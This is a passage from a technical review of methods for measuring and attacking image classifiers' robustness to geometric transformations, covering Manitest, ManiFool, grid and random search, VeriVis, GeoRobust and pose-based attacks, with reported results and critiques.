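Finding the smallest transformation requires comparing different kinds, such as a quarter turn and a shift of 50 pixels. Their parameters have different units, and the ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its original position. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the changes in the image as it is gradually transformed.

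They start from a transformation group, a family in which applying one member after another gives another member and every member has an inverse. Rotations form a group with one parameter, and shifts form a group with two. Similarity transformations combine shifts, rotation and scaling and have four parameters. Affine transformations add shear and separate scaling of width and height, for a total of six. Projective transformations, which imitate a change of viewpoint, have eight. The rotations between −30 and 30 degrees are not a group, because two turns of 20 degrees make a turn of 40, which is outside the range. A search over a whole group therefore does not keep the parameters within such bounds.

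Applying every member of the group to one image produces its image manifold. At any point on this surface, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can begin to change. The Jacobian J describes these directions in a matrix with one column per parameter, and each column lists how fast every pixel changes as that parameter grows. (Ideal images with sharp edges have no tangents, but bilinear sampling supplies them for digital ones.)

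The length of a path on the manifold is the sum of the ℓ2 distances between successive images along it, in the limit of very small steps:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖dI_γ(t)/dt‖ dt

Here γ(t) is the transformation at stage t of the path, and I_γ(t) is the image it produces. The geodesic distance d between two transformations is the length of the shortest path from one to the other.

The white bar from earlier is 20 pixels tall and 3 wide. As it slides sideways, 20 pixels darken along one edge and 20 brighten along the other, so the path grows by √40, or 6.3, per pixel of movement. Dividing by the ℓ2 size of the image, √60, gives 0.82 per pixel. The distance along the path is therefore 2.4 for a three-pixel shift and 8.2 for a ten-pixel shift, while the straight-line distance is 1.4 for both.

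The invariance score of a classifier f on an image I is the normalised distance from the identity e, which leaves the image alone, to the nearest transformation τ that changes the label:

Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ)/‖I‖, over all τ with f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

The classifier's score is an average over many images, and a higher score means a more robust classifier. The reference is the classifier's prediction on the original image, not the true label.

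### Manitest spreads outwards over a grid

Manitest, the method of Fawzi and Frossard, computes the score by fast marching, a method related to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It lays a grid over the parameters, with points half a pixel apart for shifts, nine degrees apart for rotations and 0.1 apart for scale. Each point's estimated distance from the original image starts at zero for the identity transformation and at infinity everywhere else.

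The algorithm then repeatedly picks the unsettled point with the smallest estimate, settles it and runs that version of the image through the classifier. If the label has changed, the search ends and the estimate becomes the score. If not, the algorithm updates the neighbours' estimates. Fast marching considers routes that arrive from between two settled points, as well as routes along grid links. Dijkstra's algorithm allows only the latter, so it overestimates diagonal distances.

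Manitest settles points in order of distance, so the first one that changes the label is the nearest on the grid. It doesn't use the classifier's gradient and can't get stuck at a local maximum. It can still miss a fooling transformation that lies between grid points, and its nine-degree spacing is wide compared with the two degrees that Engstrom and colleagues use. Its distances are also approximate. They are guaranteed to converge to the true ones as the grid gets finer only if the image changes equally fast in every direction of the parameter space. Fawzi and Frossard report that the estimates were accurate in practice when the grid was fine enough.

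Classifiers with similar accuracy could have different scores. On MNIST, a convolutional network had a test error of 0.7 per cent and a score of 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier built on fixed filters that tolerate small deformations had an error of 0.8 per cent and a score of 2.1. Training on randomly transformed digits raised the score of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier with no built-in tolerance of movement, by about half. It then scored higher than the convolutional network, which had trained without transformed digits. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10 than on digits. For photographs with an average score or less, a person could hardly see the change that fooled a three-layer network.

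The disadvantage of Manitest is that it needs a lot of computation. The master's thesis *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017), which contains an early version of ManiFool, gives an example. A point that can be reached in 3 steps on a line takes at least 9 on a plane and 27 in three dimensions, because the algorithm has to settle every nearer point first. Each step also takes more computation in higher dimensions, because every point has more neighbours.

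### How ManiFool takes a step

ManiFool follows a single path towards the boundary at which the label changes. Suppose first that there are only two labels, and let f(x) be the score of the original label minus the score of the other. The search starts at the original image, where f is positive, and lowers f towards zero.

Each step begins with the gradient ∇f over the pixels. Following it directly would add speckle to the image and leave the manifold. ManiFool projects it onto the tangent space, using the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian:

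û = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f

The product Jᵀ∇f is the gradient with respect to the angle and shifts, so ManiFool starts with the same local information as the plain gradient attack. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for how strongly each parameter changes this particular image.

For example, suppose a one-pixel shift changes the image by 6 units of ℓ2 distance, a one-degree rotation changes it by 1 unit, and the two changes are orthogonal. Suppose also that f falls by 0.6 per pixel and by 0.2 per degree. An ordinary gradient step shifts the image by three pixels for every degree it rotates it. But per unit of change to the image, the rotation lowers f by 0.2 and the shift by only 0.1. After the correction, ManiFool rotates the image by 12 degrees for every pixel it shifts it. This matters when the aim is a small transformation, and the user doesn't have to choose how many degrees to treat as equal to one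 pixel.

The length of the step comes from a line search, and a share γ of the previous step carries over as momentum:

uᵢ = λᵢ · û/‖û‖ + γ · uᵢ₋₁

ManiFool chooses the step size λᵢ that lowers f the most. The thesis version transforms the image with a range of λ values, runs the results through the network as one batch and keeps the best value. Kanbak had found that large fixed steps sometimes moved away from the boundary and small ones took too long. The line search is in effect a small grid search along one line, so it can pass over a dip that would stop a search with short steps.

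The step u is a direction in a flat space, and ManiFool has to convert it into an actual transformation. For each parameter j there is a fixed matrix Gⱼ, called a generator, which describes an infinitely small movement. The matrix exponential builds the full transformation from these:

τ = exp(Σⱼ uⱼGⱼ), where exp(X) = 1 + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …

and 1 stands for the identity matrix. Using only the first two terms would distort the image. For a rotation of 30 degrees, they would move the point (10, 0) to (10, 5.2), which is 13 per cent farther from the centre than it was. The full series moves it to (8.7, 5), at the right distance.

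ManiFool then checks whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the next step begins from the new image. Each use of bilinear sampling blurs the image slightly, so Kanbak's program combines all the steps so far into one transformation and applies it to the original image every time.

For a classifier with many labels, ManiFool runs a separate search towards each of the most probable other labels. For each search, it redefines f as the original label's score minus the target label's score. A search stops as soon as the classifier outputs any label other than the original. ManiFool then returns the transformation with the smallest geodesic distance from these searches.

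### Measuring the distance along a direct path

Comparing those results requires their distances, but fast marching would bring back the computation that ManiFool is meant to avoid. Kanbak and colleagues instead assume that the shortest path is the direct one. They take the matrix logarithm of the final transformation, which undoes the exponential, and divide the result into many small equal parts. They apply these in turn and add up the ℓ2 distances between successive images. For a 20-degree rotation, this means rotating the image in small steps and summing the changes.

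Kanbak tested the assumption on 200 MNIST digits with three random shifts each, of up to six pixels in each direction. The direct distances were about 5 per cent shorter on average than those from fast marching, and the correlation between the two was 0.9988. A constant bias does little harm to a ranking of classifiers. But the test covered only shifts, for which a direct path is the natural guess. Paths that combine rotation, shifting and scaling could differ more from the shortest one.

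### The comparison on 1,000 digits

Kanbak and colleagues tested both methods on a network with two convolutional layers, using 1,000 MNIST images. They allowed ManiFool up to 50 steps in each search and used the direct distance for both. The last column follows from their scores.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool, seconds per image | Manitest, seconds per image | Excess of ManiFool's score |
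|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9% |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 | 23.9 | 5% |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 | 34.6 | 7% |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 29.5 | 1% |

Manitest is more accurate in every row, as expected, since it examines every nearer grid point first. ManiFool is about as fast as Manitest for shifts alone and six to ten times as fast for most of the larger groups.

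Similar averages don't show that the two methods agree on each image. The thesis notes that ManiFool sometimes finds a smaller transformation than Manitest because the best one lies between grid points. These cases lower ManiFool's average and can hide others in which it missed a small transformation and found a larger one. A finer grid would lower Manitest's scores and widen the gap between the averages. Kanbak and colleagues do not report the grid spacing, how many of the 1,000 searches failed, or how they treated failures in the average.

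ManiFool's speed advantage over Manitest does not extend to grid search in general. Manitest has to compute a distance for each point it settles, while a plain grid search inside a box does not. If ManiFool ran all 50 steps for each of the nine other digits, it would need 450 backward passes, plus several forward passes per step for the line search. The 775-point grid needs 775 forward passes. Following the manifold may therefore save no computation for rotations and shifts within fixed limits.

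### What the earlier version missed

The thesis reports ManiFool's failures, including many for shifts. The thesis's version used a line search but no momentum. At every step, it picked the label that looked nearest instead of searching towards each label separately.

| Transformations | Parameters | Digits on which the early ManiFool found a fooling transformation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 60.7 |
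| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 92.6 |
| Similarity | 4 | 96 |
| Affine | 6 | 99.1 |
| Projective | 8 | 99.2 |

Kanbak attributes the failures on shifts to local minima and to oscillation, in which the nearest label changes from step to step and the search goes back and forth between two opposite directions. Both problems were worst with few parameters.

Each larger group here contains the smaller ones, so it also contains more fooling transformations, some of them nearer. Success would therefore probably rise with group size even if the extra parameters did not help the search get around obstacles. The rise is consistent with the conjecture of Engstrom and colleagues that low dimension makes the peaks harder to escape, but it is not clear evidence for it.

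The thesis also gives contrary evidence from a second method, iterative projection. This method first makes a small pixel change that fools the classifier, then looks for the transformation whose result is closest to that altered image, and repeats. It found fooling shifts for 99.9 per cent of digits, so the early ManiFool missed about four in ten because of how it searched. When iterative projection could use rotations as well as shifts, its success rate fell to 82.2 per cent, even though every shift that had worked before was still available. Kanbak attributes the drop to the rotation angle, which alters the image more than a shift does and so dominates the gradient. ManiFool's factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects this imbalance. In gradient searches, the relative scale of the parameters can evidently matter as much as their number.

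On the digits where the early ManiFool succeeded, its score was 19 per cent above Manitest's for shifts and 25 per cent above for similarity transformations. The published version cut these gaps to 9 and 1 per cent, but its running time per digit rose from 0.34 to 2.6 seconds for shifts and from 0.22 to 3.1 seconds for similarity transformations. Manitest's times hardly differ between the two studies, so different computers are unlikely to explain ManiFool's slowdown, and much of its improvement probably comes from searching more.

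### Why it may do better than plain gradient ascent

ManiFool differs from the gradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues in several ways that should help it. It doesn't limit the size of the transformation, so it can continue until the label changes, while their attack fails if the nearest fooling transformation in its direction lies just outside its limits. But an unlimited shift can eventually push a digit out of the picture, and the blank image that remains gets the same label whatever the digit was. The size of the transformation ManiFool finds is therefore a better test than whether it finds one.

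The separate searches towards other labels also work somewhat like restarts. They all begin at the original image, but each follows a different gradient. At a point where no small change raises the score for "7" relative to "1", one may still raise the score for "9" relative to "1". ManiFool also uses differences between scores, which should help where the cross-entropy loss is flat.

Kanbak and colleagues write that the line search and momentum improved accuracy and made local minima less likely, but they give no figures with either one removed. Theau and Ducoffe's runway tests are a reason for caution, because their gradient attack also had momentum and an adaptive step but still did worse than random search. Any search that stays close to its current best point can get stuck, even if it doesn't use gradients. Barbany Mayor tried an evolution strategy, a local search that makes random changes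 to the best transformation so far and keeps improvements. On MNIST, accuracy under this attack was 37.6 per cent after ten tries and 37.9 per cent after a hundred, compared with 27.2 per cent after ten independent random draws.

The obvious experiment would compare ManiFool with grid search and worst-of-10 within the rotation and translation limits used by Engstrom and colleagues, and remove ManiFool's features one at a time. None of these studies did this.

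### How close is it to exhaustive search on photographs?

In concurrent work, Engstrom and colleagues considered it unclear how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search, because they had found so many peaks in the loss. They also found ManiFool's distance measure harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts.

On MNIST, a gradient search came within a few per cent of the grid's average distance, although the plain gradient attack had fallen far short of the grid on the same dataset. This partly answers the first complaint, since it shows that the failure of one gradient attack doesn't mean they all fail.

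But MNIST may be a favourable case for ManiFool. Score differences help in the flat regions of MNIST's loss landscapes, but help less with the many low peaks of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on those two datasets because Manitest takes so much computation. This is understandable for ImageNet, but Fawzi and Frossard had already run Manitest on CIFAR-10 in 2015, with all four similarity parameters. Comparing the two methods on a few hundred small photographs would have been feasible and would have settled much of the dispute.

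The complaint about interpretation also has some merit. When the white bar moves up or down, only its short ends change, so a vertical shift has a normalised length of 0.32 per pixel. A score of 1.7 then means about two pixels sideways or more than five vertically. An engineer who knows that a camera may tilt by ten degrees can't tell from an average score whether the classifier will still label images correctly. But a box allows one-pixel and three-pixel shifts equally and doesn't measure how close an image came to failing. Because the two measures capture different things, a low score on one doesn't determine the result on the other.

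### A missed transformation makes the classifier look more robust

Like the other searches, ManiFool reports only transformations that do fool the classifier, but smaller ones may exist. Apart from errors in measuring distance, its score can therefore be too high but not too low.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a photograph when it is rotated between 11 and 15 degrees clockwise, and wrong again beyond 25 degrees anticlockwise. If the classifier's confidence falls slightly as the photograph begins to turn anticlockwise, ManiFool follows that direction and returns a rotation of 25 degrees, although the smallest rotation that causes an error is 11. Manitest, with its nine-degree spacing, would also miss the nearer interval, because its points at 9 and 18 degrees lie on either side of it, and would return 27 degrees. A grid with two-degree spacing would find the failure at 12 degrees.

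Leaving failed searches out of the average creates a different error, which could raise or lower the result. The remaining digits may be the easiest to fool, or they may just have smooth landscapes. In the thesis, the shift scores leave out nearly 40 per cent of the digits.

These errors matter most when they differ between classifiers. The plain gradient attack came much closer to matching grid search on a pixel-robust CIFAR-10 network than on a standard one. If ManiFool's success varies as much, a network could get a higher score just because it is harder to search.

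### Scores on ImageNet

Kanbak and colleagues scored seven convolutional networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs each: AlexNet, three ResNets of different depths and three VGGs of different depths. Within the ResNet and VGG families, deeper networks scored higher for both similarity and affine transformations. Neither depth nor the number of weights fully explains the scores. ResNet-18 has more layers than VGG-16 but scored lower, and VGG-16 has more weights than ResNet-50 but scored lower.

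They also tested random transformations, as a check that doesn't depend on a gradient search. According to the supplementary material, they chose a random direction in the tangent space and extended it until the direct path had the required length. For each network, they then looked for the length at which half of these transformations changed the label.

Depth helped within each family on this measure too, so the effect of depth is probably real. But the order between families changed, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were more robust to random transformations than the VGG networks. This may be a true difference between typical and worst cases, or ManiFool may have missed more on some networks than on others. It's impossible to tell which from the scores without an exhaustive search.

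Averages also hide how much scores differ between individual photographs. Among ten examples of similarity transformations that fooled ResNet-18, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 7.47. A network with a good average can still misclassify many images after a barely visible movement.

### Training on ManiFool's images

ManiFool can also supply training data. Kanbak and colleagues further trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at half the usual learning rate, on images that ManiFool had pushed across the decision boundary with affine transformations. For comparison, they did the same with the ordinary training images and with images changed by random transformations whose distance equalled the median of ManiFool's.

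| CIFAR-10 network | Score for affine transformations |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.13 |
| After one more pass, ordinary images | 1.10 |
| After one more pass, random transformations | 1.55 |
| After one more pass, ManiFool's transformations | 1.78 |

Random transformations of the right size account for about two thirds of the improvement, and the search accounts for the rest. Accuracy on unmodified test images fell by 0.6 per cent.

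Kanbak and colleagues also measured the increase with ManiFool, so part of it could mean that the network had become harder for ManiFool to fool, not more robust. The trained network did make fewer mistakes on random affine transformations. Its error rate fell by more than 20 per cent at a distance of 2.5, which supports a real improvement over the original network. Kanbak and colleagues don't show the same curve for the network trained on random transformations, so the evidence that ManiFool's search improves on random transformations still depends on ManiFool's own score.

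Engstrom and colleagues judged this training less effective than their worst-of-10 training and attributed this to the difficulty of gradient searches. They had no common measure for the comparison, because one study reports average distances over affine transformations and the other reports accuracy within fixed limits on rotation and shift.

### Later uses

Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, applied ManiFool to two medical datasets, one of 1,300 photographs of skin lesions in ten classes and one of 11,617 regions cut from mammograms. They transformed each image with ManiFool until a separate network's predicted label changed, then shortened the last step until the network classified the image correctly again. They trained new networks on an equal mix of these images and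 the originals.

| Network and images | Test images, random augmentation (%) | Test images, ManiFool (%) | Random affine changes, random augmentation (%) | Random affine changes, ManiFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, skin | 78.6 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 79.0 |
| VGG16, skin | 80.8 | 82.6 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| InceptionV3, skin | 80.5 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet18, mammograms | 82.5 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
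| VGG16, mammograms | 83.8 | 84.4 | 65.5 | 80.9 |
| InceptionV3, mammograms | 84.5 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 73.3 |

The gains range from zero to almost 3 points on unmodified images and from 6 to 15 on randomly transformed ones. The comparison favours ManiFool, though, because the random augmentation used only rotations and horizontal flips, while ManiFool's images and the altered test images also included other affine changes, such as scaling and shear. Training on random affine transformations might have produced much of the same benefit. Paschali and colleagues also use the average distance of ManiFool's images to measure a network's robustness, but that measure depends on the same search. The accuracies in the table are evidence that ManiFool makes useful training images, but they don't show that it finds the smallest transformations that fool a network.

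The original code seems to have fallen out of use. C4DT's *ManiFool* (2019), a software catalogue entry last updated in March 2024, lists the project as inactive.

Researchers working on other problems over rotations still use gradient steps on the manifold, but no longer rely on them to find the right region. *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) looks for the rotation of a function's inputs that lets it split into simpler parts. Gradient descent on the manifold of rotations is guaranteed to find the best answer to this problem only if it starts nearby, so the method first computes the loss on a grid of rotations and starts from the best point. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), which is about returning a transformed image to its usual pose before classification, describes a similar approach that refines the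 results of a random search with gradient steps. Its other options include gradient descent from many starting points, which still can't cross between disconnected parts of a group, such as from ordinary images to mirrored ones.

An attacker could use ManiFool in the same way. The attacker would choose the region with a coarse grid or a few dozen random draws, then take manifold steps to shrink the transformation to the edge of the fooling interval, even when that edge falls between grid points. In the example with two intervals, starting at 12 degrees clockwise would lead to the correct answer of 11 degrees, regardless of the direction of the slope at zero.

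## What can replace the grid when it becomes too expensive?

A rotation with two shifts has three parameters, so a grid with ten values for each takes 1,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward pass through the network. An affine transformation has six parameters, so ten values for each take a million queries. In general, m values for each of n parameters take m^n queries. The largest search space in recent work has 69 parameters, and even two values for each would take about 6 × 10²⁰ queries.

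A coarser grid soon becomes useless as the number of parameters grows. A budget of 1,000 queries allows ten values per parameter with three parameters, but only three values each with six. For an angle between −30 and 30 degrees, that means testing only −30, 0 and 30.

The number of random draws a tester needs depends on q, the share of allowed transformations that fool the classifier, and only indirectly on the number of parameters. But q can fall quickly as parameters are added. Suppose the classifier is wrong only when every parameter lies in a particular third of its range. With three parameters, q is 1/27, and the tester needs 80 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a transformation that fools the classifier. With six, q is 1/729 and the tester needs 2,183 draws. Real classifiers are less regular, since an extra parameter may also create new ways to fool them.

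### What a grid can miss between its points

A grid says nothing certain about the angles between its points unless there is a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. Take the margin again, which is positive where the answer is wrong. If the margin changes by at most K per degree, and two angles s degrees apart have margins f₁ and f₂, then the margin between them is at most

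(f₁ + f₂)/2 + K·s/2

Suppose the margin is −0.5 at 10 degrees and −0.3 at 12 degrees. With K = 0.2, the margin can't exceed −0.2 between those angles, so the classifier is right at every angle from 10 to 12. With K = 0.5, the limit is +0.1, and the tester has to try more angles.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, give the same kind of limit for several parameters. If the function f changes by at most Lⱼ per unit of parameter j, and hⱼ is the width of the box in that parameter, then one query at a point p limits f everywhere in the box:

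max f ≤ f(p) + Σⱼ Lⱼ·hⱼ

If p is at the centre, half of each width is enough. In the 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues, every allowed transformation has a grid point within 1 degree and 0.75 pixels in each direction. The grid would therefore prove that a classifier is robust on an image if the margin at every grid point were below −(L_θ + 0.75·L_u + 0.75·L_v), where L_θ is the constant for the angle and L_u and L_v are the constants for the two shifts.

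The constants are hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A larger constant is also valid, but it requires a finer grid. If K is ten times too large, a grid over three parameters needs about a thousand times as many points to give the same guarantee.

Batten and colleagues avoid this by applying the Lipschitz limit to the pixels instead of the network. Bilinear sampling has a known maximum slope in each square between four pixels, which lets the researchers compute a guaranteed upper limit on how fast each pixel's value changes with the angle. They use this limit to enclose each pixel's values between straight-line segments, then give these bounds to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no image within them changes the label.

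The proof covers every angle in the range, but it takes a lot of computation even for small networks. For a network with two convolutional layers and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the method proved robustness for 48 per cent of 50 MNIST digits, compared with 20 per cent when each bound was a single line. The average time was 17 minutes per digit.

### Testing every distinct image

Another way to close the gaps is to use the fact that digital images are not continuous. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built VeriVis, a tool that tests every different image a transformation can produce. It assumes that the software moves each pixel to the nearest whole-number position, without averaging. Under this assumption, most tiny changes of angle leave the image unchanged.

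As an image turns, each pixel follows a circle around the centre. It moves to a new grid position only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. Pei and colleagues compute the angles of these crossings for every pixel and sort them. The image doesn't change between neighbouring angles on the list, so a finite number of tests covers the whole range.

For rotations of up to two degrees either way, their table gives at most 8,370 angles for an image 100 pixels wide, 95,496 for one 224 pixels wide and 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide. (Their introduction gives 95,496 for the 299-pixel image, which conflicts with the table.) The number of angles grows roughly with the cube of the width, because a wider image has more pixels and the outer ones cross more lines.

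Even in this narrow range, VGG-16 changed its answer at an average of 8,783 angles per photograph over ten photographs, about 9 per cent of the maximum for its image size. Inception-v3 did so at 45,643, or about 20 per cent.

VeriVis needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on networks of any size, and an image that passes every test is certain to be safe within the tested range. But combining transformations multiplies the number of tests. Rotation alone took 12 minutes per image for VGG-19 on a laptop. Adding shifts of up to 10 pixels, which the table lists as 400 positions, would require 38 million tests and take more than three days per image. Pei and colleagues also tested commercial image-recognition services, but only with transformations that need few queries. At $0.001 per query, a full set of rotations would have cost about $95 per photograph.

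The guarantee also depends on the rounding. With bilinear sampling, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so the list of crossings no longer covers every possible image. Rounding each value to one of 256 brightness levels would make the number of possible images finite again, but far larger than before. The results for rotation therefore don't carry over directly to Engstrom and colleagues' attacks.

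Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. That comparison covers only brightness changes, and it counts every harmful brightness level separately. One harmful level is enough to show that a classifier isn't robust on an image, so the ratio overstates VeriVis's advantage for a tester who only wants to know whether the classifier is robust on that image.

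### How DIRECT chooses where to look

If the tester can't cover the whole box evenly, the next best option is to use more queries where a failure seems likely while still searching the rest. DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), a search method from 1993, does this. Wang and colleagues built their tool GeoRobust on it. When Theau and Ducoffe varied the camera's roll in the runway tests, GeoRobust caused more failures than any other tool.

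DIRECT first queries the centre of the box, then cuts the box into thirds and queries the centres of the new pieces. A piece is worth cutting next if its centre has a high margin or if it is large, since a large piece leaves more room for the margin to rise. A Lipschitz constant would determine how much weight to give to size. DIRECT doesn't need the constant, because it cuts every piece that would be the best choice under some value of it.

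Suppose the only parameter is an angle between −30 and 30 degrees. DIRECT has queried 0, −20 and 20 degrees, found the highest margin at 20, and cut the piece containing 20 again.

| Angle queried (degrees) | Width of its piece (degrees) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20 | −3 |
| 0 | 20 | −4 |
| 13.3 | 6.7 | −2 |
| 20 | 6.7 | −1 |
| 26.7 | 6.7 | −1.5 |

If the margin can change by at most K per degree, it can reach at most −1 + 3.3K in the piece around 20 degrees and −3 + 10K in the piece around −20 degrees. The piece around 20 degrees has the highest bound when K is below 0.3, and the piece around −20 degrees has the highest when K is above 0.3. DIRECT therefore divides both. It doesn't divide the other three yet, because for each of them there is another piece of the same size with a higher margin.

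With several parameters, DIRECT queries points a third of a side away from the centre, in both directions along each of the longest sides, and cuts the box so that the best results end up in the largest new boxes. It skips boxes that could improve the best result only negligibly, so that the search doesn't spend all its queries around one peak. In every round it also cuts one of the largest remaining boxes. It therefore examines every region eventually and, unlike a gradient attack, can't stay stuck on a low peak.

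GeoRobust selects boxes slightly differently from DIRECT. In the main tests, it cuts up to two boxes of each size per round instead of one, because a graphics processor can run many images through a network at once. This uses more queries but fewer rounds. GeoRobust also stops cutting a box once the box reaches a minimum size.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error. Rescale the parameters so that every side of the box has length 1, and let K be the Lipschitz constant in those units. After T rounds, the best value found differs from the true optimum by less than

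K·(T + 1)^(−1/n)

Halving this limit takes about 2^n times as many rounds, which is 8 times for three parameters and 64 times for six. Reducing it to a tenth of K takes about 10^n rounds, so the rounds needed for the guarantee grow at the same rate as the points in a grid. Tests with four parameters allowed 150 rounds, which gives a limit of 0.29K. K is the most that the margin can change from one side of the box to the other, so a search with an error of almost a third of K could easily miss a wrong answer. GeoRobust may still find the worst case much sooner, depending on the shape of the loss landscape, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

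### What "verified" means in GeoRobust's results

GeoRobust also estimates how far the margin could rise above the highest value it has found. It takes the steepest slope measured between neighbouring queries and calculates how much the margin could increase at that rate within the box around the best result. If the margin would still be negative after that rise, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

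This is not a proof, because the slope between two queried points never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant but can be far below it. For example, if the margin were −2 at −20, 0 and 20 degrees, every slope would be zero and the estimated maximum would be −2, even if the classifier were wrong at 13 degrees. Further queries make such a mistake less likely but don't rule it out. The calculation also covers only the box around the best result, and the worst transformation may be in another box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a true limit only if the search has found the right box.

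The distinction matters for the comparison with earlier verification methods on CIFAR-10. TSS and GSmooth average a classifier's answers over random changes to the input and derive guarantees that hold with high probability. DeepG computes limits on the pixel values and passes them through the network layer by layer. The figures for these earlier methods come from previous papers.

| CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Scaling by up to 30% |
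|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust, "verified" | 74.8 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Grid search | 74.8 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| Attack from the TSS study | 76.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| TSS, certified | 70.6 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| GSmooth, certified | 65.6 | not reported | 54.3 |
| DeepG, certified | 62.5 | 10.6 | 0.0 |

A certified accuracy is a proven lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while grid accuracy is an upper limit. Wang and colleagues say GeoRobust outperforms the earlier methods because its verified accuracy is higher, but that figure is an estimate that agrees with the grid.

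That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because GeoRobust ended up doing a grid search itself. In these one-parameter tests, it could cut the range into thirds at most five times, which gives 3⁵ = 243 pieces, and it used 244 queries on average. It therefore examined practically every piece, with angles less than a tenth of a degree apart for the 10-degree range.

DIRECT makes a real difference only when there are more parameters. The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 that classifies 74 per cent of unmodified ImageNet images correctly. The limits are 20 degrees for rotation, 22.4 pixels for each shift and 10 per cent for scaling. The number of queries per image is in brackets.

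| Transformations | Parameters | GeoRobust | Random draws | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58% (667) | 58% (2,000) | 58% (2,000) |
| Shifts | 2 | 57% (1,046) | 57% (4,000) | 59% (5,000) |
| Rotation and shifts | 3 | 46% (1,187) | 51% (6,000) | 49% (10,000) |
| Scaling and shifts | 3 | 57% (1,170) | 60% (6,000) | 57% (10,000) |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 4 | 46% (1,295) | 49% (8,000) | 46% (100,000) |

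With all four parameters, GeoRobust lowers accuracy as far as the grid does with about 1/77 of the queries, and takes 4.5 seconds per image instead of 251. Random sampling uses six times as many queries as GeoRobust but leaves accuracy three points higher. In one case, adding scaling also makes random sampling less effective. Random shifts leave 57 per cent accuracy, but random shifts with scaling leave 60, even though the search with scaling makes more draws and still includes every plain shift.

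By the paper's definition, GeoRobust's accuracy in the first column counts only verified images, so an image can lower it even if the search found no transformation that fools the network. For another ResNet-50, the paper reports that GeoRobust failed to fool the network on 54.0 per cent of images but verified only 31.1 per cent. So the 46 per cent for rotation and shifts, three points below the grid, doesn't prove that GeoRobust found failures that the grid missed. A fair comparison of the searches would count only the images on which each one fooled the network.

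With three parameters, GeoRobust isn't an obvious improvement. It uses 1,187 queries, compared with 775 for the grid of Engstrom and colleagues, whose images and ranges of angles and shifts were slightly larger. The query savings start to matter when a fourth parameter is added.

Wang and colleagues used this efficiency to test 18 ImageNet classifiers, including several vision transformers, on all four parameters. The most robust, a large BEiT transformer, fell from 85.6 per cent accuracy on unmodified images to 65.6 per cent under attack. A Swin transformer fell from 80.2 to 34.6 per cent. GeoRobust verified only 13.2 per cent of images for Swin, leaving more than a fifth undecided by its own criterion.

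### Gradients as a finishing step

An experiment with three-dimensional objects suggests that gradient steps can improve on the result of a broad search. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered computer models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in different poses. A pose has six parameters, three for position and three for rotation. They did not restrict rotations to small angles, so a bus could be upside down. Inception-v3 correctly labelled only about 3 per cent of random poses of a typical object.

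Finding a wrong answer was therefore trivial, so Alcorn and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a pose that received one particular wrong label. For each object, they chose the 50 most common wrong labels in random poses and ran 50 trials per label with each of three search methods.

Every trial began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances from the camera. The search then ran for 100 iterations, starting from the pose with the highest probability for the target label. Random search drew new poses from the most promising range of distances, while the other two searches followed a gradient.

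An ordinary renderer has no usable derivatives, so one gradient search estimated them by finite differences. It changed each parameter w slightly in both directions and compared the losses:

slope ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2))/h, with h = 0.001

The other gradient search used a differentiable renderer, which replaces some of the abrupt steps in drawing an image with smooth ones so that the chain rule applies.

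| Search, after a random start | Trials that reached the target label (%) | Highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 0.29 |
| Finite-difference gradient | 92 | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer's gradient | 32 | 0.22 |

The figures are medians over object-label pairs. Finite differences did best, so a gradient over six pose parameters can sometimes be useful. But the search started from the best of 300 random poses, and nobody ran it from a single random pose.

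The gradient method also used far more queries than random search. It represented each angle by its cosine and sine, which made nine numbers in all, and each number needed two renderings per step. That comes to 1,800 renderings in 100 steps, compared with 100 for random search. These extra queries may explain part of the 14-percentage-point gain. A comparison with 1,800 random poses would show how much the gradient itself contributes.

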